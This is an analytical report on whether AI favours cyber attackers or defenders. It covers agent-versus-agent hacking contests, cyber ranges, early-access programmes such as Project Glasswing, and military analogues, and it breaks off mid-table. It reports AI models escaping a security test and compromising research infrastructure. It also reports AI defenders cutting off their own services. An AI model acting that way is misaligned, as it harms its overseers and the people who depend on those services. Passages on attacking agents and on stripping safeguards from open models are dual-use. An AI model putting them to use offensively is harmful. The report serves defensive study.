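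How much a memory-safe language helps varies by program. Stenberg estimates that one would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 confirmed flaws in 2026, or 17%. The other 67 were mistakes that a programmer can make in any language. In the model, removing those 14 flaws lowers the peak from about 20 zero-days to about 17. A less thoroughly tested C program may well have a larger share of memory errors and so benefit more.

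Rewriting most large programs used to take too much labour to be practical, but AI has made it much cheaper. A Rust version of curl appeared in November 2026, and its makers say they spent $8,600 on it. AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

Stenberg isn't impressed. The agents had an unusually good specification, since curl has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and the models had trained on its code for years. Passing those tests also doesn't rule out flaws that nobody thought to test for. While the agents were working, curl's developers merged more than 300 changes that the copy lacks, including about 200 bug fixes and a few repairs to security flaws. Unless someone kept translating these changes, the copy would retain flaws that the original no longer has.

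Formal proof can rule out more kinds of flaw than a change of programming language. Developers specify exactly what a program must never do, then prove mathematically that no input can make it do so. A separate program checks every step of the proof. AI is well suited to writing these proofs because the checker rejects faulty ones, so a model can fail thousands of times without doing any harm. Once the checker accepts a proof, an attacker gains nothing by spending more compute on searching for the flaws that the proof rules out.

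The proof covers only what the developers wrote down, and it relies on the hardware and the checker working as they should. The hospital might prove that its program never shows a patient's record to anyone without permission. That wouldn't stop a thief who logs in with a doctor's password, because the program would still be behaving as proved. Each time the developers change the program, they have to check that the proof still holds.

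## Who wins when AI attackers and AI defenders meet on a live network?

A hospital can still stop a thief who has a doctor's password if it notices the strange login and locks the account before the thief reaches the records, so the thief has to pass for a doctor until he gets to them.

On a live network, the defender has to detect an intruder, contain the damage and repair the weakness that let the intruder in, all while keeping services running. Suppose 10,000 people log in to a hospital's network each day, one of them an intruder, and the hospital's AI defender flags the intruder but also wrongly flags 1% of the staff, or about 100 people. Locking every flagged account would stop those staff from opening patient records, but checking each account first would give the intruder more time.

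### Twenty-three short contests

The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* took place on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking exercises. Two teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each had 15 minutes to defend its own machine and break into the other's. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while each attacking agent was given only the address of the other team's machine.

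The 23 contests included 46 attempts at each job. In the table, p is the probability of a difference from the break-in rate at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal.

| Result | Number out of 46 | Share | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
| Defender also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
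| Defender also kept every attacker out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The 54.3% patching rate and the 28.3% break-in rate measure different things. Patching one flaw doesn't necessarily prevent a break-in, since the attacker may use another flaw or may already be inside. In the paper's contest records, 8 of the 13 break-ins were into machines whose defenders had patched something. Attackers got into 32% of the machines with a patch and 24% of those without. The numbers are small, and machines with obvious flaws are probably easier both to patch and to enter, but one patch clearly wasn't enough to keep attackers out. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites the contests as evidence that defending agents "out-patch attackers", although the attacking agents weren't trying to patch anything.

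When a defence had to keep services available, either side could have had a sizeable advantage, since the 95% interval for the attackers' lead ran from −14 to +22 percentage points. The higher p-values therefore don't show that the two sides were equal.

Uptime decided 10 of the 11 contests that had a winner, because the teams in those 10 tied on attack points. The other 12 contests ended in draws. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw and interrupted their own services.

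The break-in rate of 28% is the closest figure here to F(D, D), since both sides had the same model and the same time. But *Cybersecurity AI* reports token use by team, not by role, so the attackers and defenders may have used different amounts of compute. People also sometimes redirected the agents. We can't tell how many attacks failed because of the defence, since there were no undefended machines for comparison. In 26 of the 46 cases, nobody got in even though the defender had either patched nothing or lost some service time.

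*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports later 20-minute matches between different models on ten machines. Most of these matches were also ties.

### The same model on larger networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did include undefended networks. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout, and was also the defender in the results below. On two of the ranges, the attacker had an hour to capture marked files.

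| Defence | Files captured, 6 machines | Files captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The number of machines the defence could reach mattered more than what it cost. On the larger network, a single agent controlling the whole network cost $1.31 to run and achieved the same result as 30 separate agents, which cost $63. An agent confined to one machine cost about $2 and made little difference, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness.

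However, the agents that stopped every attack on the 30-machine network did so by making every server unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted this as complete success because they didn't score uptime. It would have failed under the stricter rule used in the 23 contests.

They also used two ranges built for professional and military exercises. The defender had the network's documentation, administrator passwords for its machines and 30 minutes to prepare.

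On the first range, a company network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when there was no defender. Against a defender, it took over only six in 12 hours, but it still gained control of the central system that manages accounts. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the new staff passwords.

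The second range modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes, contained it 16 minutes later and lost none of its 15 machines. The run may have been too short to show a clear win for defence, because it ended after less than seven hours, and an attacker facing no defender had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the range. A smaller model also lost no machines there, even though it installed its firewall rules on the wrong computer. Most of the protection came from the network's strong passwords and existing limits on login attempts.

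On the company network, the smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus took two hours. The smaller model then failed to change the passwords, locked itself out and lost 11 machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to frontier AI, describes such tools as unreliable and hard to embed safely in working systems. An AI defender needs broad control to protect a whole network, and that control also lets it do more damage by mistake.

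These results show that an AI defender can slow or stop an AI attacker using the same model, but not who wins with equal compute, because nobody matched the two sides' budgets and each professional range had only one run per defending model. *RvB* (2026) also gives both sides the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they take turns. The defender makes repairs after receiving the attacker's report, which a defender on a live network doesn't have.

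### What an undefended range can show

The best-known results on AI intrusion come from cyber ranges with no active defender. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such range, The Last Ones, in which stealing data from a company's internal database takes 32 steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in April 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. It therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

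A completion rate on such a range measures how well a model can plan and carry out a long attack when nobody responds. A model that can't finish an undefended range would probably do no better against active defenders, so a low rate is much stronger evidence about defended networks than a high rate is. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI planned to add ranges with real-time incident response.

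### When AI defence makes attacking AI more valuable

A defence can give the attacker something to use, as the monitoring system did on the company network. In an earlier run, where both agents shared a computer, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords.

*The Adversarial Discount* models a more general version of this problem, in which attackers use AI to make the defender's AI less effective. The probability of a breach is

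q = q₀·h(a) / [q₀·h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here a and d are how intensively the attacker and defender use AI, and q₀ is the probability of a breach if neither uses AI. h(a) is the boost that AI gives the attack, which starts at 1 and rises with a, but by less and less. δ(a) is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI, which falls as the attacker uses more AI, and s measures how well the defender can use the warning signs on its network.

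The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a breach = [q₀ / (1 − q₀)] × h(a) / (1 + δ(a)·d·s)

More attacking AI raises the odds by increasing h and by reducing δ. The proportional increase from a small addition to a is

h′(a)/h(a) + |δ′(a)|·d·s / (1 + δ(a)·d·s)

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change. The second term is zero when the defender uses no AI, because there is nothing to weaken, and it grows as d grows. Deploying more AI defence therefore makes attacking AI more effective at raising the odds.

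With moderate erosion, the attacker's best investment first rises with the defender's and then falls. It falls because the gain in the probability of a breach, q, is the proportional gain in odds multiplied by q(1 − q), which becomes small once breaches are rare.

To see what happens at equal investment, let q₀ be one half and s be 1. Suppose h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + βa), where β sets how quickly attacking AI erodes the defence. The paper uses this form for δ but doesn't specify h, so the square root is only an illustration.

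If both sides invest 3 units, h is 2. Without erosion, the defence term is 1 + 3 = 4, so the odds are 2/4 and the attacker succeeds 33% of the time. If β is 1, each unit of defence is a quarter as effective, so the defence term falls to 1.75, the odds rise to 2/1.75, and the attacker succeeds 53% of the time.

| Investment by each side | No erosion (β = 0) | Slow erosion (β = 0.1) | Fast erosion (β = 1) |
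|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| 15 | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 99 | 9% | 50% | 83% |

When erosion is slow, equal investment helps the defender at first and the attacker later, which is the reverse of the pattern for zero-days. This happens because δ(a)·d cannot exceed 1/β at equal investment, while √(1 + a) keeps growing. If the attacker's boost levelled off, the breach probability would too, possibly well below 50%.

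The answer therefore depends on how quickly AI erodes defences and whether its boost to attacks runs out, and the paper doesn't estimate either from data. Equal values of a and d also don't necessarily mean equal compute. The two sides might not keep matching each other, because each stops investing when another unit isn't worth its price.

Defenders can reduce the erosion by attacking their own systems first. The paper argues that they can't eliminate it, because they must turn each finding into a change that won't interrupt service, while attackers can adapt immediately.

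### Knowing the network against needing only one way in

The defender has the plans and passwords for its own network and can watch every machine, while an attacker has to work out the layout from inside. In the model, this advantage depends on combining what the defender sees across systems. Suppose the hospital has ten systems and a fixed capacity to examine warnings. If it examines each system separately, s falls from 1 to 0.1 for each. With 3 units of investment on both sides and no erosion, the breach probability per system rises from 33% to 61%. If a warning on one system is just as useful for spotting the intruder on the others, s returns to 1 and the probability to 33%.

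*The Adversarial Discount* concludes that full sharing neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more systems to attack. This holds for how much each side gains from a little more investment, but not for the overall chance of a breach. Under the paper's formula for combining systems, an attacker with a 33% chance of breaching each of ten systems has a 98% chance of breaching at least one.

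Attackers can also profit when most of their attempts fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) discusses criminals who want to profit from many victims rather than break into a particular one. If such a criminal attacks 1,000 hospitals with a 1% chance of success at each, they will get into about ten.

Within one well-monitored network, failure hurts the attacker more than the defender. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each, the attacker finishes unnoticed 60% of the time. At 20%, that falls to 11%. On the healthcare and government range, the attacker set off 4,157 alerts before the defender blocked it, even though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told it to be stealthy. They warn that the noise probably made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter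 attacker.

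## How much is a head start worth?

In these contests, the attacker and the defender had the same AI model from the start. The developer of a new model can instead give it to defenders first, so that they can fix the worst flaws before attackers match their model and compute.

Anthropic announced a scheme of this kind, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it acted quickly because similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It also gave members credits for running the model, so they received extra compute as well as a better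 model.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved the members into a broader programme that has three levels of access and is open to applications from any security team.

OpenAI launched a similar programme in February, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's public models refuse many hacking requests, and the programme gives vetted defenders versions that refuse fewer. Attackers may therefore have much the same model as defenders, but can't get it to do as much. By April, OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

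OpenAI's October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may be brief. It proposes that governments require AI developers, the companies that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control.

### How many flaws can defenders fix in time?

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how the value of a head start depends on its length. Suppose defenders find a share f of the remaining flaws each month, attackers get a comparable model after H months, and each fix takes p months to reach the systems that need it. A fix arrives in time only if defenders find the flaw in the first H − p months, so

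share fixed in time = 1 − (1 − f)^(H − p)

If f is 30%, H is 4 and p is 1, defenders have three useful months of searching. They fix 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the flaws in time. If p is 3, they have only one useful month and fix 30%.

If repairs take three months, doubling the monthly find rate to 60% would raise the share fixed to 60%. Shortening the repair time to one month instead would raise it slightly more. If repairs take four months or longer, none will be finished in time, however much compute the defenders use to search.

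In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker's peak number of zero-days is a quarter of the flaws present, so fixing flaws beforehand also lowers that peak. For a program with 100 flaws, fixing 66 lowers it from 25 to 8.5, while fixing 30 lowers it only to 17.5. The defender may do better if attackers later use the same AI model as the defender, since it would tend to miss the same flaws. But the formula leaves out the flaws that new code adds during the head start.

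### How long does the head start last?

Attackers are most likely to catch up by using open-weight models. Developers publish these models' trained parameters, so anyone can run the models and remove their safeguards. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks and found that they performed like US models released four to seven months earlier.

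If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an open equivalent between August and November 2026. The lag could be longer for a model that was an unusually large advance. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4.

Mosk took fix times from the records of the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers and publishes the details once a fix is available. Before Glasswing began, its member firms typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw and fixed only 28% within 90 days. Firms can move faster when attackers are already using a zero-day, with a median of nine days from detection to patch, according to research that Mosk cites.

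The table combines these repair times with both ends of the four-to-seven-month range, still assuming that defenders find 30% of the remaining flaws each month.

| Time to fix | Fixed in time, 4-month head start | Fixed in time, 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 73% | 91% |
| 1 month | 66% | 88% |
| 3 months | 30% | 76% |
| 110 days | 13% | 70% |

A four-month head start achieves little at the usual pace of repair, but the same firms could fix most of the flaws if they treated each one as an emergency. They may not have enough staff to do that for thousands of flaws at once. The 30% figure is also invented, because nobody knows how many flaws remain, so nobody can tell what share a search has found.

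A US executive order signed in June 2026 seeks a much shorter head start. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before release. If a fix takes a month to deploy, none of the flaws found in that month would be fixed before release, although repairs could begin earlier.

### Why does a patch also inform attackers?

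The repair times in the table end when the software maker releases a fix, but the hospital still has to install it. Until it does, the release can make the hospital less safe, because attackers can compare the program before and after the fix to work out what the flaw was. They can then write an exploit and look for systems that haven't installed the fix. AI makes the comparison quicker. Earlier research that Mosk cites found that attacks using a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after the flaw becomes public.

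Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) write in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian paper on cyber defence, that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours. Mosk's records show how much this time varies. They cover flaws published from January 2024 to March 2026, and the times below include only flaws with public evidence of exploitation by late October 2026.

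| Maker of the software | Share of flaws exploited | Median time from publication to first evidence | Already exploited when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 2.4% | 0 days | 57% |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 1.4% | 6 days | 44% |
| Chinese firms | 1.6% | 175 days | 25% |
| All other firms | 1.5% | 17 days | 41% |

For over half of the exploited flaws at Glasswing firms, installing the fix on the day it came out would have been too late for the first victims. Only finding the flaws earlier could have helped them. As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploited about 98% of published flaws. A hospital that could predict which 2% they would exploit could install the fixes for those first and take more time to test the rest.

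More compute can make it faster to find a flaw and write a fix, but other delays remain. Someone has to decide whether the proposed change is acceptable. Microsoft publishes fixes monthly and Oracle quarterly, and a hospital may then need to wait for a quiet night to restart its server.

Fixes lag behind findings in Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help open-source developers. On 25 October 2026, the project had 1,995 findings in 68 programs, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). It had written patches for 679 of them, and developers had accepted 466. Not every finding is a serious flaw, and acceptance doesn't mean that users have installed the patch.

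The developers have good reason to check. In its own review of more than 130 accepted changes, Trail of Bits found 21 cases where a change had broken or slowed something. None broke a security protection, but a change that stops a hospital's program from loading test results can be as harmful as an attack.

Repairs go much faster when one person controls the whole system. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking an AI agent to check his personal website. The agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. He didn't need approval from other developers, and an outage wouldn't have disrupted anyone's medical treatment.

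### What happened at the firms with early access?

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, measures what Glasswing changed by comparing 13 member firms with 267 Chinese firms. The members are the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of the 267 could have gained access later. The main comparison covers the six months before the April launch and the six months after.

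The study counts the software flaws that each firm disclosed, using the international catalogue of flaws and China's national database. Mosk then takes the change at the Glasswing firms and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms, a method known as difference-in-differences. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general improvement in AI tools, cancels out. The equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

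where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows some firms to disclose more than others at all times, and the month effect allows for months when everyone discloses more. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, access more than doubled disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, adding about 36 a month to an average Glasswing firm's earlier 29.

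Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a record, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash reveals. Firms didn't get slower at fixing flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative.

After the launch, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. This is weaker evidence of success for defence than it seems, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

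The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall this far even if no attacks are prevented. If attackers exploit seven of 500 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If firms then disclose 1,500 and attackers still exploit seven, it falls to about 0.5%. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution. Attackers weren't using the extra flaws. Finding them might have prevented later attacks, but the study can't yet show that it did.

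Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used in those months, so a real reduction might not have appeared yet. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to distinguish from chance over six months. The estimates rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction.

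### How far can we trust the comparison?

Anthropic chose large American firms whose software much of the world depends on. The Chinese firms are far smaller and averaged 0.6 disclosures a month before the launch. Five of them, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. A test that set Glasswing's start date a year earlier found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

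When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the evidence for any rise was weaker. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing after that. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference, since the effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Still, the headline doubling depends on a comparison with Chinese firms, which are quite unlike those in Glasswing.

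Disclosures are also an indirect measure of security, because they count flaws that someone found and decided to publish. They may understate what Mythos Preview found. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Most of the flaws may therefore have been waiting for fixes.

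Disclosures may overstate the effect of Mythos Preview. The firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to about 32, but this accounted for only about a third of the increase in disclosures. Reports from outsiders, who didn't have the model, roughly tripled, and most of that increase came from researchers who had no credited flaws in 2024. If newcomers using public AI tools preferred American software to Chinese software, the method would attribute some of their work to Glasswing.

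The study also doesn't test equal compute. Only defenders had access to Mythos Preview, and their use of it was subsidised. So the study measures what firms did with a time lead. Mosk notes that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the two sides' relative capabilities.

### Who should get the model first?

Giving a few firms early access leaves everyone else's software exposed. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control, because Chinese and Russian firms can't use the model to repair their products. Some of the benefit reaches outsiders. A researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, though the drop may partly continue an earlier decline. A Chinese hospital also benefits when it installs a repaired version of Linux.

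According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company has given access to its AI to NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used it to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. This partly answers the objection about poorer defenders, but countries outside the American alliance remain excluded.

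Others object to the restrictions themselves. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI argued against limiting such models to a small group of approved partners. The security researcher Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, where he calls for the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring for abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more chips, and that attackers will avoid closely watched services when they can modify an open model instead.

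Even vetted access can be too limited to be useful. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found that AI models often refused their requests. Some researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's general tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

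The choice between narrow and broad access depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes. Suppose a narrow release covers the software that contains 20% of all flaws and keeps the model from attackers for seven months. A broad release covers 80% but reaches attackers after three. With 30% found each month, the formula gives these results:

| Time to fix | Narrow release, share of all flaws fixed | Broad release, share of all flaws fixed |
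|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 41% |
| 3 months | 15% | 0% |

The broad release fixes more than twice as many flaws as the narrow one when repairs are quick, but none in time when repairs are slow. These invented figures give every flaw equal weight, which understates the value of the narrow release if developers choose the most critical software first. But they show that Saxe's case is stronger for a cloud service that updates itself every day than for a hospital that updates four times a year.

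### What can cut a head start short?

A leak could end a head start immediately. Glasswing members use Mythos Preview through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so Anthropic can cut off a stolen account, but it couldn't recall the model's parameters if someone copied them. Such a theft is plausible. OpenAI's blueprint acknowledges that the company's models escaped a security test in 2026 and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. An outside attacker with a similar model might be able to compromise such infrastructure too.

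A list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. While it waits for fixes, Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic hash of each flaw's details, a short code that lets it prove later that it already knew them. The hash reveals nothing useful to attackers, but the details are still stored on a computer, where attackers could steal them.

Even without a leak, one company can't control how long the head start lasts, because others are building similar models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Glasswing's launch. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI restricts dangerous uses, so GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily give attackers the same capability. But the head start ends when any developer releases a comparable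 model without effective safeguards.

Governments can also interrupt a head start. Murray's *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks* reports that in June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to block access to Mythos and another advanced model, Fable, because the government feared that foreign adversaries would misuse them. If such a block covers defenders, they lose time for searching while developers of open models keep working.

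### Was the window three to five months?

In May 2026, an executive at Palo Alto Networks estimated that defenders had a window of three to five months, which would have closed between August and October. The company sells security products and was a Glasswing launch partner, so it benefits when customers feel rushed. It had also used Mythos Preview, which gave it better information than most.

In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned that models capable of serious attacks were months away from being widely available. Before the end of August, Brockman wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. Yet on 21 October, OpenAI still described the window as open. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, AI agents can now carry out long cyber operations by abusing open-weight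 models. OpenAI sells defensive tools, so its statements aren't independent confirmation.

The estimate of three to five months was roughly right if the window closes once attackers have open models that can run long operations. It was probably too short if the window stays open until attackers can match Mythos Preview, since GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in a US government assessment in July. Mosk's count of exploited flaws can't show whether the estimate was right, because its comparison with other large firms includes only flaws published by the end of May.

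The two-month range in the estimate also matters a great deal to defenders who are slow to fix flaws. If fixes take one month and defenders find 30% of the remaining flaws each month, they fix 51% of the flaws in time with a three-month window and 76% with a five-month one. If fixes take three months, they fix none in time with the shorter window and 51% with the longer one.

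## Does the answer hold for armed forces?

If two neighbouring countries both double the size of their armies, an invasion may become easier or harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growth on both sides helps the attacker when both armies are small and the defender when both are large, the same pattern they find for software flaws.

### Breaking through a front

The model has N points along a front where the attacker might strike. To break through at one of them, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force there. It can't usefully send more than M units to one point, because beyond that they get in each other's way and make an easier target for artillery.

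The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force D evenly along the front. The attacker puts M units at as many points as it can. If its army exactly fills k points, the force that breaks through is

E[S] = k × (M − B × D/N)

or zero if the bracket is negative. The bracket is what remains of each attacking group after it has destroyed the defenders in front of it.

Suppose the front has ten points, B is 2, M is 1 and the two armies are equal.

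| Units on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Units through at each attacked point | Total through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With 5 units, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker needs more than one unit at a point to break through, but only one fits there, so an attacker with 10 or even 100 units would do no better. Once the defender has N × M / B units, a larger army doesn't help the attacker.

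The defender of a program has to find nearly every flaw, but military defenders need only half the maximum force at each point because they fight from cover. Under the traditional military rule of thumb, which sets B at 3, a third would be enough.

The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 depended on the same two limits. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread out over many possible sites. But one of the beaches was already getting congested, so the Allies couldn't have landed many more troops there. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every likely landing site more comfortably.

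The model assumes that all points are alike and that no reinforcements arrive during a battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing these assumptions doesn't remove the pattern, and a 1991 model with several dozen parameters also predicts it.

New weapons can change the model's parameters as well as the size of the armies. In Ukraine, drones seem to have lowered M. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) describes a "kill zone" at least 10 to 15 kilometres deep, where soldiers hide in groups of about five and Russian assault teams have only three or four members. If M fell from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the defender would need only 2.5 units to close the front. That fits the failure of large armoured attacks. However, drones also kill defenders, and small teams can still get through where the line is thin.

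### Missiles and drone swarms

Suppose that a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. If the ship divides its D interceptors evenly among A missiles,

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

When D equals A, the expected number of hits grows in proportion to A. If P is 70% and Q is 50%, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce 1.5 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 15. The ship would need 300 interceptors, three for each missile, to bring the expected hits back to about 1.5. The share of missiles that hit stays at 15% when both sides grow equally, but a ship may sink after only a few hits.

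A defender with many interceptors would win if they could fill the air so densely that no missile got past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt they could, because the interceptors would interfere with each other. If they are right, saturation, one of their four conditions for the defender to win eventually, would not be met.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible with drones, which can hover, coordinate their positions and take on several attackers in turn. Taking on several attackers isn't enough by itself. If three defending drones could each try in turn to stop every attacker, 100 attackers would score 1.35 hits on average instead of 15, but 1,000 attackers would still score 13.5. The pattern reverses only if the defenders cover every approach to the target, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call plausible but far from certain. This matters less if guns turn out to stop more attacking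 drones than defending drones do.

Ukraine's defence against Russian long-range drones hasn't reached saturation. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. For every 1,000 drones launched, that would mean 30 getting through instead of 230. But if Russia launched 10,000, 300 would get through even at the higher rate. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends cheaper interceptors such as propeller-driven gunships, "accepting that there will always be more" drones (Breaking Defense, 2026).

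### Drones against jamming in Ukraine

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that the effects of changes in numbers are easier to predict than the effects of a new kind of weapon, because armies have to discover the tactics for a new weapon by trial and error. The war in Ukraine is an unusually clear example of this process. Here the attacker is whoever flies the drone and the defender is whoever tries to stop it, so Russia and Ukraine each play both roles.

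*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces the contest between drones and jamming from the spring of 2022. Ukraine first used commercial drones to spot Russian columns from 8 to 10 kilometres away, and Russia responded by jamming the radio links between the drones and their pilots. By early 2023, pilots were also flying small drones directly into targets, and during that year jammers shrank from truck-sized machines to devices a soldier could carry. Jamming also worked against other weapons that relied on radio signals, cutting the accuracy of one type of guided artillery shell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

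Drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable appeared in 2024. Jamming has no effect on a signal sent through a cable, but the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. The Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare specialists, says Russia fielded these drones first and Ukraine followed shortly after. Kostiuk and colleagues say Ukraine had been experimenting with the idea since 2022 but struggled to produce the drones in quantity, while Russia increased its production from November 2024.

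The number of fibre-optic drones in use mattered more than who had the idea for them. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, a Russian unit called Rubicon used them in spring 2025 to damage or destroy hundreds of Ukrainian vehicles in the Kursk region within a few weeks, after which the Ukrainians retreated. In August 2025, DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* still described Ukraine as racing to catch up.

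Jamming also led developers to put AI on drones. A pilot chooses the target, and software on the drone tracks it over the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. Kostiuk and colleagues judge that Ukraine is ahead of Russia in using such software on small drones, though Russia has added automatic guidance to some of its weapons.

| New measure | Who gained | For how long |
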